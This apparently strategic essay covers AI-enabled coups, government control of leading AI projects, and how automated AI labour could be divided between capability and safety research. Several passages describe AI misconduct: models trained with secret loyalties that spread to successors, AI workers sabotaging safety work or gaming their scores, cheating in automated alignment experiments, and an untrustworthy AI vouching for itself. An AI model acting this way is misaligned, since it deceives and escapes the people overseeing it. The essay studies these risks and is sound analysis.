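Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. They describe three ways it could help a small group take over.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one person. If a president replaced soldiers with robots that obeyed only the president, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

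The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model to serve the company's interests while appearing to serve its customers. If the army bought that model and the model helped design its successor, the hidden loyalty could spread throughout the armed forces.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They could use it to develop weapons, plan strategy, influence voters or break into computers while everyone else relied on much weaker systems. According to the report, exclusive access makes the first two dangers worse, because the AI could advise a president on which systems to put in the army or help a chief executive hide a secret loyalty. A plot might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

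The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the description of a podcast with Davidson, puts the chance of such a coup at about 10% over thirty years. This is a rough judgement, and the danger would be greatest when one project was far ahead, which is the position an AI-empowered project aims to reach.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several other parties. They also recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

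Some of these safeguards conflict with the idea of a single project. A government can't buy from several independent suppliers if the project has shut down all the others. Sharing the model also increases the risk of theft. If each organization that holds a copy has a 5% chance of having it stolen each year, the chance that at least one of five copies is stolen is 23%. The project could avoid much of this risk by letting outsiders use and test the model on the project's own guarded computers. Courts, legislators and rival agencies would then have equally capable AI to help them check what the project was doing, but they couldn't copy the model.

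A company, a government and an international body would each have different problems running such a project. Companies already have the models and the researchers, but no legal authority to inspect or disable anyone else's computers. A company that tried would be attacking its competitors and probably foreign states. It would also answer mainly to its board and shareholders, who may not know what its AI can do.

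A government has legal authority over companies at home, and its spies and soldiers can protect the project. But putting a government in charge also alarms foreign rivals the most, and it gives the AI to the people best placed to use it in a coup. Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites could easily spot a national project in the American desert, and that many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens.

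An international project gives rivals less reason to attack because they would share in its success. It would also be harder for any one leader to misuse if several governments had to approve important decisions. But it would take longer to set up, and its members could copy the technology and leave. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

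In a mixed arrangement, the United States could build the system but be able to disable a foreign data centre only if two other governments turn their own electronic keys. If one of those governments is China, a Chinese attack on the project becomes less likely, though China can also block action against its own companies. The keys must also be impossible to bypass, because if American engineers could bypass them within a day, China would have to treat the system as an American weapon.

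International control is therefore the best of the three if there is time to arrange it. If there isn't, a national project with outside inspectors and divided authority would be safer than a company acting alone, though still unsafe. A company's best contribution may be to develop the tools and then let others decide whether to use them.

### Government intervention in 2026

Dewey's first condition was that a strategy should survive government involvement. In 2015 people mostly had to guess what governments might do, but there is now some evidence from the United States.

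In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order said it didn't create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, concluded that companies now faced a licensing system in practice.

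A plan that assumes a company will be free to use its best AI as it likes fails Dewey's test. The government could use powers it already had, without nationalizing Anthropic or passing a new law. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, about a fifth of a three-month lead. The effect on such a lead could have been smaller, because a company may still be able to use a model for research after withdrawing it from customers. But a government that can stop sales at such short notice could probably stop a company from using its AI against foreign computers.

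The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is less strict. In November, the law firm Arnold & Porter described it as voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

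Auditors could help with some of the dangers of a single project, for example by looking for secret loyalties or checking who can use the most powerful models, but it's too early to know whether they will have enough access. The Accord also restrains the government much less than it restrains the companies. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Government involvement could make a coup easier if officials can examine the best models before anyone else and nobody can check what they do with them.

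A company that hopes to end the risk period therefore has to plan for its government as a partner, a regulator and a possible threat. Before the AI is ready, the company should settle who may order it to act against other projects and who can veto that order. Otherwise, the government will be able to decide both questions by itself.

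## What should AI workers do first, and what can be left to them later?

A project that has automated its research may have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of skilled workers and only a few months to use them. They all run on the same chips, so using more copies of the AI to build the next model leaves fewer to look for flaws in the current one. People have to decide how to divide these workers' time, and which questions to answer themselves beforehand rather than leave until AI can help.

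### Five kinds of work

A project has good reason to assign AI workers to further capability research, because a more capable AI would do every other job better. But this research also shortens the time until the AI could overpower the people running it.

Some AI workers could work on the control problem through alignment research, for example by finding out why a model deceives its users and training it to stop. Others could build defences against misuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra gave examples such as repairing flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them, and detecting new pathogens sooner.

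AI could also help with negotiation and verification. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI delegates that could learn each side's secrets, work out a deal, report only the deal and forget the rest. Two rival states might use such delegates to agree on terms for inspecting each other's data centres.

Strategy research covers what the project should be doing, including whether to slow down, what to offer its rivals and how to divide its workers among these jobs.

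Progress on one job can help with another. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) point out that better information security would limit the spread of powerful models, which could make it easier for developers to agree not to race.

### The case for moving workers to safety early

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. One could drive an intelligence explosion. In the other, AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next AI safe, measure its risks and hold back development when necessary. If abundant AI labour goes to capability research but not to safety research, AI will probably soon be too capable to control, unless the control problem is fairly easy or people can slow development a great deal.

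An invented example shows how much labour might need to go to safety research. Suppose a project's AI is two capability levels below the highest level the project could operate safely. If all the workers did capability research, the AI would rise one level a month. Workers who did safety research would raise the highest safe level, but perhaps more slowly.

| Progress per safety worker, compared with a capability worker | Share of workers needed to stay safe | Time until AI passes the safe level with half the workers on safety | With 0.1% on safety |
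|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | never | 2 months |
| Half | 67% | 8 months | 2 months |
| A tenth | 91% | 4.4 months | 2 months |

The last column comes from Cotra's view that the plan's most likely cause of failure is companies not carrying it out. She thinks a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. The leading companies all say that AI will help make later AI safe, but as of her October 2025 interview, none had said what fraction of its AI labour would go to this work.

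Competition explains why they might not. In the middle row of the table, a project that puts two thirds of its workers on safety advances at a third of its full speed. An equally productive rival that started six months behind and ignored safety would catch up in nine months. As a commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out, one developer's caution also doesn't protect humanity from the other developers. A careful project therefore needs to put some workers on negotiation and verification too.

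Carlsmith suggests that the best time to slow down may be when AI can transform safety work but can't yet overpower humanity. AI couldn't help much during an earlier pause, and a later one would mean working with systems that could take over. But this period may be very short or may not exist. Carlsmith also admits that people have good reason to distrust a company that races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment. Earlier pauses might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practised.

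Cotra expects the period between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence to last about a year by default. The plan needs at least about six months, and would fail if the takeoff took days or weeks. She would rather stretch the year to ten or twenty, advancing slowly instead of stopping for ten years and then jumping. She doesn't see moving AI workers to safety work as an alternative to a pause, since a complete pause would mean putting none of the world's AI labour into further capability. The default is nearly 100%, and many levels in between are possible.

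A sudden change of this size would be hard for any large organization, so companies should raise the share of AI labour on safety gradually, starting now. A law requiring them to use half their computing power for safety would need regulators who could tell safety research from capability research, and a private agreement between companies might break competition law. Funders would also find sudden change hard, since a foundation that needs four layers of approval to pay one researcher will struggle to spend a billion dollars on AI labour within a month.

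### Two experiments in automated safety research

Two experiments from 2026 show that AI can do useful alignment research by itself, at least on problems with a clear score.

The first concerns how people could supervise an AI that is smarter than they are. Researchers study this by having a small model teach a larger one. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the student has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

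(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two team members spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat comparisons. The best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings. After five days and a combined 800 hours, they had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

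The improvement didn't always carry over to other tasks and models. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. One of the leading methods raised the score of a much larger commercial model by half a point, which was too small a gain to distinguish from chance. The AI workers also sometimes found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

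The second experiment covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 on each kind for up to 48 hours. A copy would propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and receive a score based on three to five tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall.

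The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a stated goal) of the gap to perfect behaviour. They also improved behaviour on a test the AI workers had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The AI workers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at about $4 an hour per worker compared with $150 for a person. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI workers could try about 150 methods on each problem and keep the best. The comparison therefore shows that AI can search cheaply, but gives little evidence about whether it has better research judgement than people.

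Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes a smaller trial that came closer to what a project in a takeoff would have to do. The team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some of that training, and the trial measured only the same ten behaviours. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

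Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiment, and none of the methods they reported came from those attempts. They warn that the cheating could be worse with an AI more determined to get a high score.

In both experiments, people had already decided what to measure. Wen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good measurements. Slow feedback may also be a problem. An AI worker whose experiments each take half an hour can run 48 a day. If a dangerous behaviour appears only after a week of continuous work, the same worker can run only about 26 experiments in six months. Capability researchers usually get faster feedback, so safety research could fall behind even if AI were equally good at both.

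### Can anyone rely on the work?

Carlsmith lists three basic objections to using AI for safety. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. An AI with its own aims might deliberately do safety work badly while doing capability work well. And an AI capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over.

The first objection is serious even if no AI means any harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many judgements that nobody knows how to check. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI workers may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research people might discover them only after a company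 had released a dangerous system.

Mistakes can also enter when people combine good studies. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model has dangerous hidden aims, so it commissions ten safety studies. A safe model would always pass each study, and a dangerous one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that lets any model pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 9%, and another thousand studies based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Studies done by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, because the copies have the same training.

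Deliberate sabotage would affect more than alignment research. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, suggested that asking a possibly hostile AI to align itself was the worst use of it. Cotra replied that a hostile AI would have just as much reason to do bad work on pandemic defences or tools that help people reason, since both would make a takeover harder.

A workforce of AIs may also behave differently from its individual members. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Good results from nine copies are therefore only weak evidence of how 100,000 copies would behave.

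Some people conclude that humans must make radical progress on alignment before using AI to work on it. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders in early 2024 thought unaided humans couldn't make that progress, and wanted to enhance human intelligence first. This would take a long time, so it would probably require a lasting worldwide pause. Carlsmith replies that refusing AI's help would mean giving up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it. MIRI's approach would be safer if governments could enforce a pause of several decades, but the pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, so a project can't count on getting one that long.

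The remaining objection is that AI may learn to do safety work too late. Cotra thinks this is less likely for the large part of safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning, where AI already greatly speeds up her colleagues' work. She expects AI to be weaker at philosophy, negotiation and policy design, because it's harder to train a system when nobody can quickly tell whether it succeeded. One remedy is to have AI workers improve AI's abilities in those areas, a form of capability research that a safety-minded project should want.

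These objections are much stronger for some jobs than for others. If an AI reports a flaw in a hospital's software, an engineer can test the claim that afternoon. If it designs a seal for inspectors to put on a data centre, both countries can try to break it. But if it writes a 900-page argument that its successor is safe, reviewers may be unable to find a single bad step in it.

A project should first assign most of its AI workers to software defences, verification equipment and the alignment problems that people can already measure. Its human researchers should spend their time designing new measurements, since the AI workers depend on these. As far as competition allows, the project should limit capability work to skills that protective work needs. Strategy research needs relatively few workers, because even 1% of 100,000 would produce far more analysis than the project's leaders could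 read.

Some protective work has to start before AI workers begin. Cotra's example is stockpiling masks and vaccines, because an AI that can design a better mask may still be bad at running the factories that make ten billion of them.

### Which questions can wait?

Deferral means leaving a question until more capable AI can help answer it. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is often sensible. If AI will soon make drug discovery far faster, extra money spent now searching for drugs by hand will matter only for the few years before it does. But their paper gives several reasons why a question might need an answer sooner.

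The problem of AI-enabled power grabs may arise before AI can help with it. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later.

The chance to answer a question well may also disappear before the problem arrives, because early decisions set precedents. States are now forming norms about autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become, and the last major agreement on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change. Preparation may also take a long time. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions.

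Finally, a fair agreement may be possible only while nobody knows who will gain the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

This opportunity shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If, for example, each side values a share of the world at the square root of its size, then in an even race a guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each side, and a 50% chance of everything is worth only 0.50. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 80%, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 to it, compared with 0.80 for the gamble. At 99%, the guaranteed share is worth only 0.005 more than the gamble, so even a small drawback to negotiating would deter the leader.

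This assumes that both sides dislike risk. A leader who thinks doubling their power would double the world's value gains nothing from the agreement at any stage. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that it would be very hard to make the winner's promise credible.

### Four questions for a project

The table applies these tests to four questions that an AI-empowered project would face.

| Question | Arises before AI can help? | Sets a precedent? | Long preparation? | Easier while the winner is unknown? |
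|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the project? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How should people divide the gains? | Mostly no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How should people treat digital minds? | Possibly already | Yes | Yes | A little |
| What is the long-run aim? | Only if somebody fixes it early | Yes | For the process | Yes |

The question of control can't wait, because whoever runs the project when its AI becomes powerful will decide what the AI works on, including whether it helps anyone challenge their authority. Replacing a chief executive or a president can take months or years, which may be longer than the takeoff. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no single person should be able to take over the government, but people who expect to gain from a takeover will resist new limits. Staff at AI companies can press for such limits now, but they will lose that power once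 AI does their work.

A promise to share the gains has to come early, because once one side looks likely to win, it loses interest in making one. The details can mostly wait. Nobody knows how large the gains will be or what form they will take, so a tax schedule written now would probably be useless. Two countries could agree on a minimum share for each and on who will settle disputes, then let later negotiators work out the rest with AI's help. Rights to resources in space may be an exception, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027.

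Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose experiences or interests might matter morally, are a harder case. We may need better science and philosophy to know which systems can suffer, and AI might help with both, but the workers themselves could be digital minds. If a project runs two million copies for a year before asking whether they can suffer, it may already have done enormous harm and made its own survival depend on treating them as property.

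But granting AI systems generous rights too early could help them take power legally. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most important work now is research on which rights would be desirable. They also suggest minimum standards, such as requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests and refuse tasks for good reasons. A project could adopt provisional rules like these and set a date for reviewing them. It should leave permanent rights, such as voting, until people understand much more.

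The question of the long-run aim is the best one to leave until later, because MacAskill's argument against choosing permanent values early applies directly to it. But someone has to keep the question open. For example, a company that sends self-replicating probes to other stars could settle who owns those stars before anyone has debated the matter. An agreement not to launch such probes without wide approval would leave time for the debate.

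A project can also choose an aim by accident. Its AI will need instructions for hard cases, such as what to do if a president's order conflicts with the constitution. Developers may write these as temporary rules, but if every later AI learns from them, they could last as long as the system does. So a project that defers its long-run aim still needs to do some early work on how people can revise the AI's instructions and who must approve the changes.

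### Asking an AI whether to trust AI

Leaving questions for AI to answer later also assumes that the AI will be trustworthy. A project's leaders might want AI's advice on whether to slow down, reveal their work to a rival government or let AI make more decisions. Before following the advice, they need to know whether the AI is reliable on questions like these. If they ask the AI, they can trust its answer only if they already know it is reliable.

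Suppose the people running a project think there is a 70% chance that their AI is trustworthy. An untrustworthy AI would always say that they can rely on it, while a trustworthy one would say so 80% of the time and otherwise warn that the question was beyond its ability. If the AI says they can rely on it, the chance that it is trustworthy falls to about 65%. An AI could also be sincere and still overestimate its own judgement.

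The problem recurs in a plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each generation of AI provides the evidence that the next is safe. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 82%. Carlsmith quotes some critics who say such plans have an "ordering error", because people need aligned AI before they can safely use AI to achieve alignment.

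This objection is decisive only if people have no other evidence, and they often have some. They can check whether an AI's forecasts come true and whether its mathematical proofs are correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that a strong record on questions like these could justify some trust on questions that are harder to check. People already trust human experts in this way, but they have much more experience of how human experts go wrong. An AI might forecast elections very well and still give bad advice about an unprecedented situation. The most important strategic decisions in a takeoff may happen only once, so there may be no record of similar decisions to judge the AI by.

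A safer approach is to use AI for arguments that people can assess without trusting their source. If an AI says that a treaty would fail because inspectors couldn't find small data centres, engineers can check that claim even if the AI has bad motives. Such an AI could still mislead them by leaving out the strongest opposing argument, so people need to do some strategic thinking of their own. If an AI says only that it has considered everything and the project should act tonight, the project's leaders can check nothing except the AI's record.

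Strategic advice from AI can therefore be useful long before anyone should defer to it. People can't leave it to the AI to decide when they should start deferring, or on which subjects. They should set the standard of evidence before the takeoff, while they still have time to debate it without pressure from an AI to hurry.

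## How can open strategic questions be ranked?

A group considering an AI-empowered project will have more open questions than people to study them, and studying a question takes time that could go to reducing risk directly. Decision theorists compare the two uses of time by estimating how much better a decision would turn out if someone answered the question first.

### The value of an answer

The value of information is

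(expected result of choosing after the answer) − (expected result of the best choice now).

*Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) cites a 1966 paper by R. A. Howard as a source of the idea, and reports that NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service, had promoted and used it for over a decade. Most research funders rely instead on consensus among experts, which interest groups can influence. Others give priority to the diseases that do the most harm, but that doesn't tell them which studies to pay for, because a very harmful disease may have no open question whose answer would change treatment. Similarly, even if fast takeoff is the greatest danger humanity faces, a particular question about it may not be worth studying.

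In a hypothetical example, a group must choose between work A, which helps more if most existential risk comes from fast takeoff, and work B, which helps more if it doesn't. The benefit of each is measured in percentage points of existential risk removed.

| | Fast takeoff dominates (60% chance) | It doesn't (40% chance) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Work B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
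| Choose after the answer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

A is the best choice now. With perfect knowledge the group could expect to remove 0.92 points, so the answer is worth at most 0.24 points. This gain comes from the 40% of cases in which the group would switch from A to B and remove 0.6 points more.

No real study is certain to succeed. If a study has a 10% chance of settling the question and otherwise yields no information, it is worth 0.024 points. The group's whole effort would remove 0.68 points through A, so about 3.5% of that effort would remove 0.024 points. The study is worth doing if it takes less than about 3.5% of the group's effort.

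Many studies might give the wrong answer. A study that was right 80% of the time would be worth 0.108 points, less than half the value of certainty. One that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because the group would do A whatever the study found. A is the better choice whenever the chance that fast takeoff dominates is above about 46%, and a negative result would lower that chance only from 60% to 50%.

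### Which questions pass

This calculation implies four criteria: the answer could change a decision, the decision matters, people can answer the question in time, and someone would act on the answer. A question that completely fails any of these is worth nothing to the group.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first criterion with a simple model of air pollution. Halving emissions from transport would prevent an estimated 375 strokes a year, with a 95% interval of about 120 to 800. A policymaker will adopt the plan only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, so on the current estimate they would reject it. Research showing that the true figure is 200 would not change that decision, but research showing that it is 700 would reverse it, and the gain would be the 200 strokes prevented beyond the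 500 needed to justify the plan's cost.

How much the decision matters depends on how much the options differ. If B removed only 0.25 points when fast takeoff didn't dominate, switching to it would gain 0.05 points instead of 0.6, and perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.02 points.

Timing can rule out even an excellent study, since a result that arrives in 2029 can't improve a decision made in 2027. Applying this criterion to a whole field puts slower work at a disadvantage, as the 2025 *Expert Survey* of AI safety research acknowledges about its own two-year horizon.

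The last criterion, whether the group would act on the answer, is easy to forget because the formula assumes it would. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the reduction in expected loss that a signal would allow if somebody used it optimally. Real organizations may not use it optimally, because they have investors, ministers and sunk costs. If there is only a 50% chance that the group would abandon A, the study is worth 0.012 points and justifies half as much effort.

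The group can roughly estimate a question's value by multiplying the four factors, then subtract the value lost by diverting effort to study it. The numbers in the next table are invented, and each 1% of effort diverted from A loses about 0.007 points.

| Question | Chance the answer favours another plan | Gain from switching | Chance of an answer in time | Chance someone acts | Value | Cost of study |
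|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does fast takeoff dominate existential risk? | 40% | 0.6 | 10% | 100% | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Can inspectors find small data centres? | 20% | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| What should humanity's long-run aim be? | 50% | 2.0 | 1% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.007 |

On these numbers, only the study of fast takeoff is worth doing. Answering the question about inspectors would be more valuable than answering the one about fast takeoff, but studying it would take too many people away from A. The question about the long-run aim has by far the largest stakes, but its answer is the least valuable because hardly anyone expects to settle it in time.

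Groups need candidate questions before they can rank them. In *Crucial questions for longtermists*, Aird collects questions for people who prioritize the long-term future, looking mainly for disagreements that explain why those people pursue different strategies. The list excludes questions on which they all agree and details too fine to affect strategy. For example, it includes the question of whether a nuclear war would be aimed at weapons or cities, but not which cities. Aird also includes questions that some people seem not to have noticed, which the formula can't find by itself.

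### Crucial considerations

A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts if we took it into account. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a hiker who keeps adjusting course by compass, then sees that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could have been pointing anywhere, so the adjustments were worthless.

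Several of them can point in opposite directions, forming what Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. The talk's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But terrorists could use it to make weapons, so we shouldn't. If responsible people hold back, however, irresponsible people will develop it first. Then again, responsible people may already be ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare. Yet serious preparation may begin only once a large project is under way, which is a reason to start one early. The ladder continues, and there may be further steps that no one has thought of.

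The argument about AI-empowered projects has already changed direction several times. A project could end the risk period, but planning to use force makes rivals race harder. Rivals may be racing anyway, but a project that gets far ahead invites sabotage. Someone who stopped at any of these steps would have felt confident, but would have chosen a different plan after considering the next one.

Bostrom infers from this that we should change our estimates less than a new argument seems to warrant. Suppose a plan seemed to reduce risk by one point, and a clever new argument implies that it increases it by one point. If half of all such arguments turn out to be wrong, the plan's expected value should fall to about zero. Bostrom also advises against hasty, irreversible actions, and recommends more analysis and a greater capacity to deliberate wisely.

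While the larger argument is unsettled, people can look for what Bostrom calls signposts, which are easily recognized quantities that we have good reason to want more or less of. "Maximize expected value" is a poor signpost because it doesn't help anyone choose between two actions. The number of people in a room is also a poor one because, although it is easy to measure, we may have no idea whether more would be better. Bostrom tentatively wanted slower progress in computer hardware, faster progress on the control problem, and a lead of many years for the first successful AI project. He found it too hard to judge whether more economic growth would be good.

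A long lead is an example of a signpost that can mislead. It gives a careful project time for safety work, as Bostrom intended, but it also gives rivals a reason to attack and makes a coup easier. Whether a longer lead is good therefore depends on who would control the project. A group that asked only how to lengthen its lead would be refining its plan without having settled whether the goal was right.

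### When to do the work

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* ends with advice on what to work on. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the final chapter, explains that a discovery can be seen as making information arrive earlier. This matters little for many problems in mathematics and philosophy, but it could be decisive for the control problem. Bostrom therefore recommends work that is urgent, useful in many scenarios and on many moral views, and likely to make good progress for the effort put in. Strategic analysis seems to meet these criteria, as does building a network of capable people and donors who can respond when the analysis changes.

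Readers in the group questioned the preference for robustly useful work, which looked to them like an aversion to unclear odds. They thought people should simply choose the plan with the best expected result. For example, a bold plan with an even chance of removing 2 points of risk or adding 1 would remove 0.5 points on average, which is better than a modest plan that always removes 0.4. But people tend to exaggerate what their own plans will achieve. If the bold plan's success would really remove only 1.5 points, its average falls to 0.25 and the modest plan is better. This is a good reason to prefer robust plans when enthusiasts make the estimates, though it wouldn't justify always avoiding risk.

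The same discussion includes an example of judging urgency badly. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared preventing hostile AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, a problem perhaps hundreds of years away. One reader pointed out that an overcrowded Mars would be easy to notice, while useful safety work might become possible only when it was nearly too late. The reader suggested choosing a test in advance, such as a certain level of AI performance, that would show when to begin. Anyone who postpones a strategic question could do the same, so that somebody is responsible for returning to it.

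Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why an hour of work can be worth much more in one year than in another. Delay helps because people are bad at seeing far ahead. Somebody might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway.

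Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course sooner. People who train early have longer to use their skills, and early recruits have more time to recruit others. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a solution needs six consecutive steps of three months each, it will take eighteen months however many people work on it.

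Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much. At the time, the median expert in one survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord's reasoning is still good, but it now leads to different advice. If AI takes over research in 2027, we can better foresee which specific research will be useful, and recruiting students who need four years of training achieves little. Choosing the right direction is still valuable if it takes only weeks.

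*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) gives another reason to work on early scenarios even when they are unlikely. If AI comes early, only people already working on safety can help, so each makes more difference than if it comes late and many others have had time to contribute. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of extra work is roughly inversely proportional to the total work done on it. Suppose the early scenario will receive 100 researcher-years of work and the late one 1,000. An extra year then does about ten times as much good in the early scenario. Even if that scenario is only a quarter as likely as the late one, the extra year is worth about 2.5 times as much there.

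In the full version, S is the problem of AI that comes within 20 years, L is the problem of AI that comes in the 50 years after that, and the value of extra work on one compared with the other is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These make work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later AI. But if work done today attracts more work in the future, work on later AI has more time to attract it. A second model that counted only this effect made work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

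Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions, so the truth is probably between them. The ratio of the probability of early scenarios to that of later ones must have risen a great deal since 2015, when nearly everyone thought later scenarios were much more likely. This strengthens the case for work on early scenarios.

### Which scenario to plan for

Planning only for the most likely date of powerful AI is a mistake. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. The forecast gave a 28% chance to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later years, so a plan made only for the next term would ignore 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, but planning for 2027 alone would be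 the same kind of mistake.

The calculation depends on both a scenario's probability and a strategy's leverage, meaning how much good the strategy would do if that scenario happened. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that much is missing from the common assumption that leverage is greatest when AI comes soon, which rests on few others being prepared and a higher danger of AI takeover.

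Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. To estimate that likelihood, two researchers each guessed the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or compromise. For 2027, one researcher's guesses were 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. That researcher's figure for 2035 was higher, at 0.27, because a slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and make a coup harder. The figure for 2045 was lower, mainly because the researchers expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Forethought gives the 2045 figure as 0.14, but the listed guesses multiply to about 0.16.

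The two researchers rated a future after 2035 about 30–50% more valuable than one after 2027. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this threshold. Funders probably don't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year, and with more time they might be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour.

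The next table shows what this means for a hypothetical funder who thinks 2027 is the most likely date. The probabilities and risk reductions are invented, and the values of the future come from the first researcher.

| Automation of AI research | Probability | Takeover risk the funder could remove (points) | Value of the future | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
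| 2035 | 30% | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 2045 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

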